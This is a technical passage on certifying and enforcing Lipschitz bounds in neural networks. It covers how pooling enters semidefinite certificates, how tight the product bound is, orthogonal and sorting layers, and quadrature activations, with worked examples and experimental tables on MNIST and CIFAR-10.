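A strided convolution shrinks the image without a separate pooling layer by evaluating the kernel only at every $s$-th position. Pauli and colleagues (2024) treat it as a rearrangement followed by an ordinary convolution. For example, a 4×4 kernel at stride 2 becomes a 2×2 kernel with four times as many input channels. The rearrangement preserves length, so the layer has the same Lipschitz constant as the ordinary convolution. Scaled 2×2 average pooling is a strided convolution whose kernel entries are all ½ within a channel and 0 between channels, so a network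 with strided convolutions can learn average pooling or something more useful. A strided convolution can't reproduce max or norm pooling, because they aren't linear.

### Pooling in the matrix inequalities

Early semidefinite methods covered only weight layers and activations. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) added quadratic inequalities for average and max pooling. LipKernel treats each pooling layer, together with the convolution and activation before it, as one layer.

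Let $\rho_p$ be the constant of the pooling layer, and suppose that pooling satisfies

$$\|\delta^{\text{out}}\|_X^2\le\rho_p^2\,\|\delta^{\text{in}}\|_X^2$$

for the gain matrix $X$ that the next layer receives. It is then enough for the convolution and activation to satisfy their own inequality with $\rho_p^2X$ in place of $X$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}F&-(C\;\;D)^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda(C\;\;D)&2\Lambda-\rho_p^2X\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

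As before, $C$ and $D$ contain the kernel, and $F$ contains the parts that don't involve it. For 2×2 average pooling, $\rho_p^2=\tfrac14$, so $X$ can be four times as large as without pooling. The inequality then allows the next layer's weights to be twice as large, which compensates for the shrinking caused by pooling.

Average pooling meets the condition for every gain matrix, because it applies the same weights to all channels. Let $\delta_j$ now be the vector of changes in all channels at position $j$ of a window. A positive semidefinite quadratic form is convex, so its value at the mean is at most the mean of its values:

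$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_j\delta_j\Big\|_X^2\le\frac1n\sum_j\|\delta_j\|_X^2 .$$

The single factor $\rho_p$ can still be too pessimistic. Take a long one-channel signal, a convolution that subtracts each entry's left neighbour from it, and average pooling over pairs, with no activation in between. The convolution doubles a signal that alternates between 1 and −1, and the pooling constant is $1/\sqrt2$, so the certificate gives $\sqrt2$. But the average of two successive differences is

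$$\tfrac12\big((u_{i+1}-u_i)+(u_i-u_{i-1})\big)=\tfrac12(u_{i+1}-u_{i-1}),$$

and the combined constant is only 1. Averaging removes exactly the alternating changes that the convolution amplifies most. The gain matrix misses this because it weights channels against each other but not neighbouring positions, and with one channel it is just a number.

### Why max pooling needs a diagonal gain matrix

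When the gain matrix is diagonal, the weighted change is a sum over channels, and max pooling satisfies the condition in each channel separately. This argument fails if the matrix has off-diagonal entries, because two channels can have their maxima at different positions.

For a counterexample, take two channels, A and B, and one window with two positions. Let

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

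so that only the difference between the two channels' changes counts. Then add 1 to both channels at the first position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A before | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Channel B before | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Channel A after | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Channel B after | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Both channels change by the same amount at each position, so the weighted input change is 0. The maximum rises by 1 in channel A and stays the same in channel B, so the weighted output change is 1. Therefore, no finite $\rho_p$ satisfies the condition. With average pooling, both outputs would rise by ½ and the weighted output change would be 0.

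For non-overlapping windows with $\rho_p=1$, every gain matrix with off-diagonal entries fails in a similar way. An off-diagonal entry lets a suitable change in one channel partly offset a change in another. If the two channels have their maxima at different positions, max pooling can pass on one change and drop the change that offsets it, so the weighted change grows.

Restricting gain matrices to be diagonal at a max-pooling boundary removes much of the whole-network certificate's improvement over the product bound, leaving only what diagonal rescaling can achieve. Norm pooling has the same problem, since its response to a change also depends on where each channel's large entries are. Average pooling and strided convolutions allow a full gain matrix. Between dense layers, the matrix can also have off-diagonal entries, whatever pooling the network uses earlier.

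A diagonal matrix isn't strictly necessary if the gain matrices before and after pooling can differ by more than a constant factor. Consider

$$f(u_1,u_2)=\max(u_1+5,\,u_2)-\max(u_1,\,u_2+5).$$

Each maximum is one channel pooled over two positions. Near the origin $f$ equals $u_1-u_2$, and the true constant is $\sqrt2$. The product bound is 2, and so is the best bound with diagonal gain matrices. Now use the matrices

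$$X_{\text{before}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.25&-0.75\\-0.75&2.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_{\text{after}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both channels have their maxima at the same position, pooling can't increase the weighted change, because $X_{\text{before}}-X_{\text{after}}$ is positive semidefinite. If the maxima are at different positions, let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes that pooling passes on in the two channels. For any change in the other channel, the weighted change is at least $2\delta_A^2$ at one position and $2\delta_B^2$ at the other. Their sum is at least $(\delta_A-\delta_B)^2$, the weighted change after pooling. An input change of $\delta$ moves both channels by $\delta$ and has a weighted value of $3\delta^2$, so these matrices give a Lipschitz bound of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Other matrices of this form bring the bound arbitrarily close to $\sqrt2$.

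Neither LipKernel nor GLipSDP, the certification method in the 2024 work, uses such pairs of matrices. Checking every combination of positions would take too long, since a window with four positions and 16 channels has $4^{16}$ combinations, more than four billion. A practical method would need a simpler condition that covers them all.

### A max-pooled network under certification

The 2024 experiments include two versions of LeNet-5, a small classifier with two convolutional layers, each followed by 2×2 pooling, then three dense layers. Pauli and colleagues trained one version with average pooling on MNIST and one with max pooling on CIFAR-10, then computed Lipschitz bounds for the trained networks. They also bounded the convolutional and dense parts separately and multiplied the results.

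| Network | Product of layer bounds | Product of the two parts' bounds | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average pooling | 15.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-10, max pooling | 109.5 | 107.7 | 82.2 |

Multiplying the two parts' bounds is equivalent to using a multiple of the identity matrix at the boundary between them. The joint bound for the max-pooled network can instead give each of the 16 channels its own weight there. This lowers the bound by a factor of 1.31, which is nearly all of the joint bound's improvement over the product. In the average-pooled network, where the matrix at that boundary can have off-diagonal entries, the factor is 1.27. The two networks have different weights and data, so these factors don't show which type of pooling is easier to certify. Diagonal rescaling alone can tighten the bound considerably at a max-pooling boundary, but this result may not carry over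 to stronger classifiers, since the max-pooled network reached only 57.1% accuracy.

### LipKernel's formulas for pooled layers

To build average pooling into a network with a prescribed bound, LipKernel leaves the formula for the kernel unchanged and changes only the factor it hands to the next layer. In one dimension this factor becomes

$$L_k=\frac{\sqrt2}{\rho_p}\,U\Gamma ,$$

and the two-dimensional version likewise divides by $\rho_p$. With 2×2 windows this doubles $L_k$.

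Max pooling needs a different formula, because $U$ generally makes the gain matrix $L_k^\top L_k$ non-diagonal. For one-dimensional signals and non-overlapping windows, Pauli and colleagues choose the diagonal gain matrix $X=\mathrm{diag}(\ell_1^2,\ell_2^2,\dots)$ directly, with each $\ell_i$ a free parameter. A second diagonal matrix $G$ with free entries $g_i$ and a matrix $\tilde U$ with $\tilde U^\top\tilde U=I$ then give the kernel:

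$$\Lambda=\tfrac12\big(G^2+X\big),\qquad(C\;\;D)=\Lambda^{-1}G\,\tilde U^\top L_F ,$$

where $F=L_F^\top L_F$ as before. These choices make $2\Lambda-X$ equal to $G^2$. The kernel's contribution, $\Lambda(C\;\;D)F^{-1}(C\;\;D)^\top\Lambda$, is also $G^2$, so the inequality holds exactly.

The two free numbers per channel show what the restriction does. The formula scales channel $i$ of the kernel by $2g_i/(g_i^2+\ell_i^2)$, and the next layer receives the factor $\ell_i$. Their product,

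$$\frac{2g_i\ell_i}{g_i^2+\ell_i^2},$$

is at most 1 and reaches 1 when $g_i=\ell_i$. At that setting the kernel is $X^{-1/2}\,\tilde U^\top L_F$. Apart from $L_F$, which comes from the layers before it, this is an orthogonal layer with rescaled channels. In the formula without max pooling, $U$ can mix the channels of the gain matrix, and here nothing does.

In two dimensions most of the kernel is already free. LipKernel first computes a positive number $\eta_i$ for each channel, which grows with the free kernel entries and measures how much of the allowance they use. Another free parameter $\omega_i$ then sets

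$$\gamma_i=\tfrac12\eta_i+\omega_i^2,\qquad\ell_i=\frac{\sqrt2\,|\omega_i|}{\rho_p\,\gamma_i}.$$

The factor $\ell_i$ is largest when $\omega_i^2=\eta_i/2$, where it equals $1/(\rho_p\sqrt{\eta_i})$. The formula also applies to overlapping windows. With 3×3 windows at stride 2, $\rho_p=2$, which halves every $\ell_i$.

As printed, the two-dimensional formula doesn't work for every layer size. It requires $\tilde U$ to have perpendicular columns of length 1, one per output channel, which is impossible when there are more output channels than rows. The number of rows is the number of input channels times the kernel width, so a first layer with one input channel, 4×4 kernels and 16 output channels would need 16 perpendicular columns with only four entries each. The matrix inequality requires only that $\tilde U$ have norm at most 1, so a small change to the formula fixes the problem.

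### A pooled network trained on MNIST

Pauli and colleagues tested LipKernel with average pooling on 32×32 MNIST images. Their network, 2CP2F, has two convolutions with 4×4 kernels and 16 and 32 channels, each followed by 2×2 average pooling, and then two dense layers. They compared LipKernel with AOL (almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers), a 2022 method by Prach and Lampert that rescales each weight matrix so that no layer's constant exceeds 1. Each figure is the average of three training runs of 20 passes through the data. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy for perturbations of length 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

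| Bound | Method | Test accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AOL | 88.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 77.2% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 91.7% | 88.0% | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| 2 | AOL | 93.0% | 89.9% | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 94.9% | 91.1% | 85.4% | 77.8% |
| 4 | AOL | 95.9% | 92.4% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| 4 | LipKernel | 97.1% | 93.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% |

LipKernel classifies more unperturbed images correctly than AOL at every bound, but its lead shrinks as the radius grows. AOL certifies more images at the two larger radii with a bound of 2, and at the largest radius with a bound of 4. With the best of the three bounds for each radius, LipKernel leads by about one percentage point at the two smaller radii, and AOL leads by 2.6 points at the largest.

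The shrinking effect of average pooling doesn't explain AOL's lower accuracy. Without compensation, two pooling layers of constant ½ would limit an AOL network's slope to at most ¼. Pauli and colleagues searched for steep slopes and found one of 0.926 in the AOL networks with a bound of 1, so these networks must compensate for the shrinking somewhere.

In the LipKernel networks with the same bound, the steepest slope found by the search was 0.759. This is only a lower bound, but it suggests that LipKernel's certificates are looser here. If 0.759 were the true constant, every certified radius could be 32% larger. Attacks on the trained networks also suggest that LipKernel's certificates are looser. With a bound of 2, AOL certifies more images at the two larger radii, but under attacks of length 1, LipKernel classifies 80.9% of images correctly and AOL 75.8%. The slack in the single factor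 $\rho_p$ may contribute, since the certificate can't account for changes that a convolution amplifies and averaging then removes.

Under a Lipschitz bound, the network with average pooling was also less accurate than a similar one that used convolutions with stride 2 and no pooling. With a bound of 1, LipKernel reached 91.7% with pooling and 96.6% without it. The gap narrowed to 3.3 points at a bound of 2 and 1.8 points at a bound of 4. Without a Lipschitz constraint, the pooled network was slightly better, at 99.3% against 99.0%. A likely reason is that averaging discards the differences within each window, and a network with a tight bound can't amplify what remains enough to make up for them. A strided convolution can learn which combinations of pixels to keep.

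The LipKernel experiments include no network trained with max pooling, so they don't show how much accuracy a network loses when the gain matrix is diagonal. Max pooling would pass on the strongest response in each window without shrinking it, but the gain matrix would have to be diagonal at both pooling boundaries.

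## Keeping the product bound and making it tight

The product bound is exact for some networks and a thousand times too high for others, so how loose it is depends on the weights and activations. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the bound doesn't need replacing. A designer can choose activations that preserve the size of changes in their input, and training can push the weights towards values that make the product tight. Certifying the network then requires computing only one spectral norm per layer.

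### Putting the bound into the loss

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give a classifier one extra score, which wins whenever the classifier can't certify its answer. Let $y_i$ be the ordinary scores, $j$ the winning class, and $K_{ij}$ a Lipschitz bound on the difference $y_j-y_i$, computed from the product bound. For perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, the extra score is

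$$y_\perp=\max_{i\ne j}\,(y_i+\varepsilon K_{ij}).$$

If $y_j$ is still the highest score, no other score can overtake it within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. With $K_{ij}=\sqrt2\,\rho$, this is the same test as the certified radius. Suppose the two best scores are 3 and 2 and $\varepsilon=0.3$. If $K_{ij}=2$, the extra score is 2.6, which is below 3, so the prediction is certified. If $K_{ij}=4$, the extra score is 3.2, which is above 3, so the network abstains.

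The extra class is never the correct label, so an ordinary classification loss penalises a high score for it. Training can lower the loss by widening the gap or by reducing the bound. The gradient of a matrix's spectral norm is $u_1v_1^\top$, the top output direction times the top input direction, so a training step on the bound shrinks only each layer's largest singular value. If classification doesn't depend on that value being so large, it shrinks until it equals the second largest.

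The loss that Tsuzuku and colleagues used to tighten their bound raises the scores of all the wrong classes. Leino and colleagues instead compare the top-scoring class only with the class closest to overtaking it, so classes whose boundaries are far away don't add to the penalty. They run only a few steps of the power method per training update, starting from the vector the previous update ended with. These estimates may be slightly too low, so after training they run the method to convergence and use only the final bound for certification.

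They then searched the trained networks for steep slopes. Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest of their three datasets, consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data | Bound from the product | Steepest slope found | Bound divided by slope | Average steepest slope near a test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

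The bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant by at most the ratio in the fourth column. The CIFAR-10 classifier has six convolutional and two dense layers, so the bound is too high by a factor of at most about 1.05 per boundary between layers. In the ordinarily trained networks of Scaman and Virmaux, the factor per boundary was between 1.7 and 2.2.

Replacing the bound of 15.8 with 11.0 would raise certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. Since the true constant is at least 11.0, even a perfect bound for all inputs could add at most six percentage points. Judging by the last column, bounds valid only near each image could certify more, but they must be computed separately for each image.

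Leino and colleagues prove that using a single bound for all inputs need not limit which points can be certified. If a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius $\varepsilon$, points from different classes must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. As with Huster and colleagues' separated examples, some function with constant 1 then certifies them all at the same radius. The theorem concerns the true constant, so it doesn't guarantee that a network with a product bound of 1 can compute the function, or that training would find it.

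### A linear model of the training pressure

Kuang and colleagues explain this tightening with a network that has no activations. Its square weight matrices must multiply to the identity,

$$W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1=I,$$

so its true constant is 1. They prove that the product bound is also 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, or $\|W\|_2\|W^{-1}\|_2$ for an invertible matrix.

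The product bound can't be below 1, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. If the bound equals 1, then

$$1\ge\|W_L\|_2\,\|W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\|_2=\|W_L\|_2\,\|W_L^{-1}\|_2,$$

and the right-hand side is the condition number of $W_L$, which is never below 1. It must therefore be 1, and repeating the argument covers the other matrices. In the other direction, a matrix with condition number 1 is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which preserves length, and for such matrices the norm of the product equals the product of the norms.

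A two-layer linear network with weights $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(a,\,1/a)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1/a,\,a)$ computes the identity for every $a>0$. Lowering $a$ from 10 to 1 reduces its product bound from 100 to 1. Kuang and colleagues argue that large networks often have similar directions in weight space, along which the bound falls but the function hardly changes.

The condition-number result requires the target to be the identity or another length-preserving map. For example, two copies of $\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt5,\sqrt2)$ multiply to $\mathrm{diag}(5,2)$, and their product bound of 5 is exact even though each has a condition number of 1.58. Any linear map can be factored so that the product bound is exact, since one factor can be the map itself and the others can be identities.

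With activations, there may be no weights that compute the same function and make the product bound tight. A ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes $|x|$ has a product bound of at least 2, whatever its weights, although the Lipschitz constant of $|x|$ is 1. A penalty on the bound must then either leave it loose or change the function. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Leino and colleagues is consistent with a changed function, since accuracy on unperturbed images was 77.0%, against 85.7% with standard training. The theorem also compares only global minima, so it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches one.

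### Orthogonal layers and sorting

One can also build layers that preserve the gradient's length. When each layer's norm is constrained, a gradient that loses length at one layer can't regain it at another. This is why a norm-constrained ReLU network must be linear if its gradient has the maximum allowed length everywhere.

Anil and colleagues combine orthogonal layers, whose weight matrices have all singular values equal to 1, with an activation called GroupSort. GroupSort divides the pre-activations into groups of equal size and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, which turns $(3,\,7,\,5,\,1)$ into $(7,\,3,\,5,\,1)$. Unless two entries tie, a small change in the input doesn't change the order, so each output copies one input. GroupSort's Jacobian is then a permutation matrix, which rearranges the entries of a vector without changing its length.

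The absolute value, which costs ReLU a factor of 2, now fits the bound exactly. Let

$$W_1=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_1$ maps $x$ to the two entries $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. MaxMin puts the larger first, giving $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and $W_2$ combines them into $|x|$. Both matrices have norm 1.

Anil and colleagues prove that if a network whose weight matrices have norms of at most 1 computes a function with one output and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each matrix can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. For these functions, requiring all singular values to equal 1 therefore doesn't limit the network any more than requiring them to be at most 1.

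They tested both remedies by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real MNIST digits and digits from a generative model. This distance is the largest difference in average output between the two sets of images that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce. A network whose slope stays closer to the permitted maximum gives a higher estimate.

| Activation | Only the largest singular value limited | All singular values set to 1 |
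|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |
| Sorting groups of nine | 1.70 | 2.31 |

Sorting in larger groups can represent some functions in fewer layers. Sorting pairs repeatedly can still sort a whole layer, as in bubble sort. Anil and colleagues found that sorting a whole layer at once was often harder to train. A convex potential layer can sort a pair in one step but not a group of three. Murari and colleagues explain that sorting three numbers may move them in a cycle. The Jacobian of a convex potential layer is always symmetric, but the matrix of a three-way cycle isn't.

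To keep matrices orthogonal, Anil and colleagues use Björck's iteration, which repeatedly replaces $W$ with

$$W+\tfrac12W(I-W^\top W).$$

Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $\tfrac12s(3-s^2)$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 over four steps. Two or three steps per training update were enough in practice, with 15 or more at the end to enforce the bound.

Convolutions need other methods, several of which Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, describe. Block orthogonal convolution assembles a $k\times k$ kernel from $2k-1$ matrices, each made orthogonal by Björck's iteration. Skew orthogonal convolution starts with a convolution whose matrix $S$ satisfies $S^\top=-S$ and applies the series

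$$x+Sx+\tfrac1{2!}S^2x+\tfrac1{3!}S^3x+\cdots .$$

The complete series preserves length, but the implementation truncates it to five terms in training and twelve afterwards. Each term requires another convolution, so the layer is slow to evaluate. Block orthogonal convolution avoids this because its kernel can be computed once and stored. During training, however, the computation needed to construct the kernel grows with the cube of the number of channels.

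### Where orthogonal layers lose length or flexibility

If no layer is wider than the one before it, an orthogonal network with GroupSort has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Each weight matrix then has perpendicular rows of length 1, so the gradient keeps its length back to the input. A network that widens and then narrows can still shrink the gradient. For example, if the first matrix in the absolute-value network becomes $W_1=(1,\,1)^\top/\sqrt2$, both neurons have the same value, so sorting does nothing and $W_2$ subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is still 1.

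Preserving length everywhere also restricts what the network can compute. If the widths never increase, each output has a gradient of the same length at every input. Such a network can represent the distance to a decision boundary, which is ideal for certification, but not a function that is steep in one region and flat in another, which many regression problems require. Anil and colleagues' replacement theorem doesn't apply to these functions, because it requires full slope almost everywhere.

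### Cosine and sine as one activation

Kuang and colleagues use an activation that preserves length without sorting. It turns each number $v$ into two:

$$v\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\cos(v/\lambda),\;\lambda\sin(v/\lambda)\big),$$

where the scale $\lambda>0$ is trainable. They call this the quadrature activation, after the electrical engineers' term for using a cosine and a sine together. As $v$ increases, the pair moves around a circle of radius $\lambda$ at constant speed. Its derivative is

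$$\big(-\sin(v/\lambda),\;\cos(v/\lambda)\big),$$

which has length 1 for every $v$ and every $\lambda$, because $\sin^2+\cos^2=1$. For a vector, each entry has its own circle. The columns of the Jacobian are therefore perpendicular with length 1, so $J^\top J=I$. Small changes keep their length exactly. Larger changes can shrink, since the straight line between two points on a circle is shorter than the arc, so the constant is 1. No neuron can be dead, because the sine and cosine are never both flat.

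The pair also removes the need for biases inside the activation. A shifted sine is a mixture of an unshifted cosine and sine:

$$w\sin(x+b)=(w\sin b)\cos x+(w\cos b)\sin x .$$

Consider $\sin x+\sin(x+b)$. As a network of two sine neurons, it has input and output weight vectors of length $\sqrt2$, so its product bound is 2 for every $b$. Rewriting it as $\sin b\,\cos x+(1+\cos b)\sin x$ moves the phase shift into the output weights, $(\sin b,\;1+\cos b)$, so the bound now depends on $b$. For $b=120°$ this vector has length 1, which is the true constant. For $b=180°$ the vector and the function are both zero.

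The trainable scales serve the same purpose as diagonal rescaling. If a network outputs $0.1\sin(10x_1)$ and $10\sin(0.1x_2)$ with both scales at 1, its weight matrices each have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. With scales of 0.1 and 10, the nonzero weights all equal 1, and the bound falls to 1, the true Lipschitz constant. Changing only a scale changes the function but not the bound, so the optimiser can adjust scales and weights together.

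A full network starts with a matrix $W$. In each of its $m$ quadrature layers, matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ combine the cosines and sines. The product bound is

$$\widehat K=\|W\|_2\,\prod_{k=1}^m\big\|(A_k\;\;B_k)\big\|_2 .$$

This bound can still be loose. The activation doubles the number of values and $(A_k\;\;B_k)$ reduces it again, so contributions can cancel, as in the orthogonal network that widens and narrows. If two neurons both compute $\sin x$ and the next matrix subtracts one from the other, the output is 0, but the product bound is 2. Training has to remove this looseness.

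### Enforcing the bound with a multiplier

Kuang and colleagues add the bound to the loss $\mathcal L$ with a weight $\mu$ and minimise

$$\mathcal L+\mu\widehat K .$$

In their classification experiments, the penalty $\mu$ starts at $10^{-4}$, and every 200 steps they multiply it by $\widehat K/\rho$, the ratio of the network's bound to the prescribed bound. The penalty therefore doubles if the network's bound is twice the target and halves if it is half the target. They call this the exponential method of multipliers. Its convergence proof covers only convex problems, and neural network training is not convex.

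During training the bound moves back and forth across the target, so it may exceed the target when training stops. One of their final classifiers had a bound of 77.60, above its target of 77.43. The computed bound is still valid, and scaling the output down by 0.23% would meet the target. The whole-network parameterisations avoid this problem.

Kuang and colleagues measured how loose the product bound remained on autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They prescribed a bound of 1, with length measured in a norm that each network learned. For quadrature networks of five widths, the product bounds were between 0.97 and 0.99, and a search found maximum slopes between 0.52 and 0.76. The bounds are therefore at most 1.3 to 1.9 times the true Lipschitz constants.

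The real excess may be much smaller, because the same search underestimated the constant in networks where it is known. In MaxMin autoencoders with orthogonalised weights, it found slopes of only 0.19 to 0.53, although the true constants must be very close to 1. These networks narrow once and widen at the end, so a change that passes through the first matrix at full length keeps that length through every later layer.

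### Tightness and the best function

A network can have a tight bound and still not be useful. The bound for a single linear layer is exact, but the layer can compute only linear functions. Methods that impose a Lipschitz constraint should therefore be judged by how well their networks perform at a given bound. Kuang and colleagues do this by comparing the methods' losses at the same prescribed bound. They leave open how well networks with a fixed product bound can approximate all functions that meet that bound.

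For one hidden quadrature layer, the absolute value shows that the restriction can be severe. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$,

$$|x|=\frac\pi2-\frac4\pi\Big(\cos x+\frac{\cos3x}{9}+\frac{\cos5x}{25}+\cdots\Big).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product bound is at least the sum of the steepest slopes of the separate waves. That sum is 2.3 for the first five waves and 3.7 for the first 50, and it keeps growing as waves are added, although the combined curve is never much steeper than 1.2. Choosing other frequencies doesn't help, because if the sum stays below a fixed limit, the waves can only approach functions without corners. So a quadrature network with one hidden layer can't approximate $|x|$ arbitrarily closely at any fixed product bound. Two neurons with either ReLU or MaxMin compute it exactly. Additional quadrature layers might remove the restriction.

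### Matrix inequalities for sorting activations

Choosing a sorting activation doesn't rule out a certificate for the whole network. The semidefinite program for ReLU and tanh doesn't apply directly, because a sorted output can switch from one input to another, which violates the slope restriction. One can write MaxMin with ReLU, since

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$
$$\min(x_1,x_2)=x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

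But the inequalities then treat the two ReLU switches as independent, so they allow both to be on at once. Both outputs would then copy $x_1$, and a change in $x_1$ would grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$, although the true Lipschitz constant of MaxMin is 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) finds that this rewriting certifies only a bound of $\sqrt2$.

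They replace the slope restriction with two properties of sorting: it never increases the distance between two inputs, and it preserves the sum of each group. Let $v$ be the change in a pair before sorting and $\delta$ the change afterwards. For every $\lambda\ge0$ and every real $\gamma$,

$$\lambda\big(\|v\|_2^2-\|\delta\|_2^2\big)+\gamma\big((v_1+v_2)^2-(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2\big)\ge0 .$$

The first bracket is never negative and the second is always zero. Each pair therefore contributes the block

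$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda+\gamma&\gamma\\\gamma&\lambda+\gamma\end{pmatrix}$$

to the gain matrix. Pauli and colleagues also allow two further families of terms, but leaving them out gave the same results in their tests. The condition on each hidden layer is then $X_{k-1}\succeq W_k^\top X_kW_k$, as it was for ReLU with diagonal gain matrices.

The two free numbers set separate weights for the pair's sum and difference. MaxMin leaves the sum unchanged and replaces the difference with its absolute value. Scaling by a positive number gives the same result before or after either operation. The certified bound is therefore the product bound after the best rescaling of sums and differences, by the same argument as for diagonal gain matrices.

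This removes all the slack from the orthogonal network with output 0. Its first matrix changes only the sum of the two neurons, and its second responds only to their difference. Choosing

$$X_1=W_2^\top W_2=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives $W_1^\top X_1W_1=0$, which certifies a constant of 0. Rescaling the neurons separately would leave the bound at 1.

Pauli and colleagues tested the inequalities on MaxMin classifiers for MNIST. They trained these networks on adversarial examples, without requiring orthogonal weights.

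| Layers | Neurons per layer | Steepest slope sampled | Inequalities for sorting | MaxMin rewritten with ReLU | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 64 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 | 64 | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 | 64 | 524 | 22,842 | – | 84,384 |

For the smallest network, trying every order of the pairs gives an upper bound of 22.0, and the new inequalities come within 3% of it. Rewriting MaxMin with ReLU gives a worse bound than the plain product in every four-way comparison shown, because the impossible switch pattern adds slack at every hidden layer.

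The 18-layer network has a product bound 161 times the steepest slope sampled. Sampling probably missed steeper slopes, but the semidefinite bound alone proves that the product is at least 3.7 times the true Lipschitz constant. MaxMin therefore makes the product tight only if the weights are also suitable. Pauli and colleagues note that many MaxMin networks have unconstrained weights because the constraints make training too difficult. The matrix inequalities can still improve the certificate for these networks.

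## What the approaches achieve when trained

At the same bound, a whole-network constraint allows every ReLU network that a layer-wise constraint allows, so the best network it allows fits the training data at least as well. Only experiments can show whether training finds such a network and whether that network does better on new images. A fair test would use the same bound, architecture and amount of computation for both constraints, but few studies do.

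### One small network at three bounds

Pauli and colleagues trained a classifier called 2C2F on 32×32 MNIST images. It has two convolutions with 4×4 kernels and stride 2, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by dense layers of 100 and 10 neurons. They trained an unconstrained version and versions with the Lipschitz bound built in through LipKernel, sandwich layers or orthogonal layers. Every version uses ReLU and was trained for 20 passes through the data. The figures are averages over three initialisations, and the last three columns give certified robust accuracy.

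| Bound | Method | Steepest slope found | Test accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unconstrained | 221.7 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | Orthogonal | 0.960 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| 1 | Sandwich | 0.914 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 0.952 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| 2 | Orthogonal | 1.744 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
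| 2 | Sandwich | 1.703 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 1.703 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| 4 | Orthogonal | 2.894 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| 4 | Sandwich | 2.969 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| 4 | LipKernel | 3.110 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

At a bound of 1, the two whole-network methods, LipKernel and the sandwich network, are clearly more accurate than the orthogonal network. They misclassify 3.4% and 2.7% of the test images, compared with 5.4% for the orthogonal network. At a bound of 4, the error rates are 1.1% for LipKernel, 0.7% for the sandwich network and 1.2% for the orthogonal network. MNIST is an easy dataset, and even the most restricted method can separate nearly all the digits when slopes of up to 4 are allowed. The 0.1-point difference between LipKernel and the orthogonal network is ten images out of 10,000.

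The lead in certified accuracy lasts longer. At the largest radius, the sandwich network is 5.5 points ahead of the orthogonal one at a bound of 1 and still 5.0 points ahead at a bound of 4. A designer can also choose the best of the three bounds for each radius. The sandwich network then leads the orthogonal one by 1.0, 2.6 and 3.6 points, and LipKernel leads the orthogonal one by 0.1, 1.2 and 1.8.

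Tighter certificates don't explain these leads, because the orthogonal network comes about as close to its permitted slope as the others and still classifies worse. At a bound of 1, it has the steepest measured slope of the three, so its certified bound is at most 4% too high, against 5% for LipKernel and 9% for the sandwich network. At a bound of 4, the figures are 38% for the orthogonal network, 29% for LipKernel and 35% for the sandwich network. One would expect this gap in accuracy if the layer-wise constraint excludes useful functions, although some methods may simply be easier to train.

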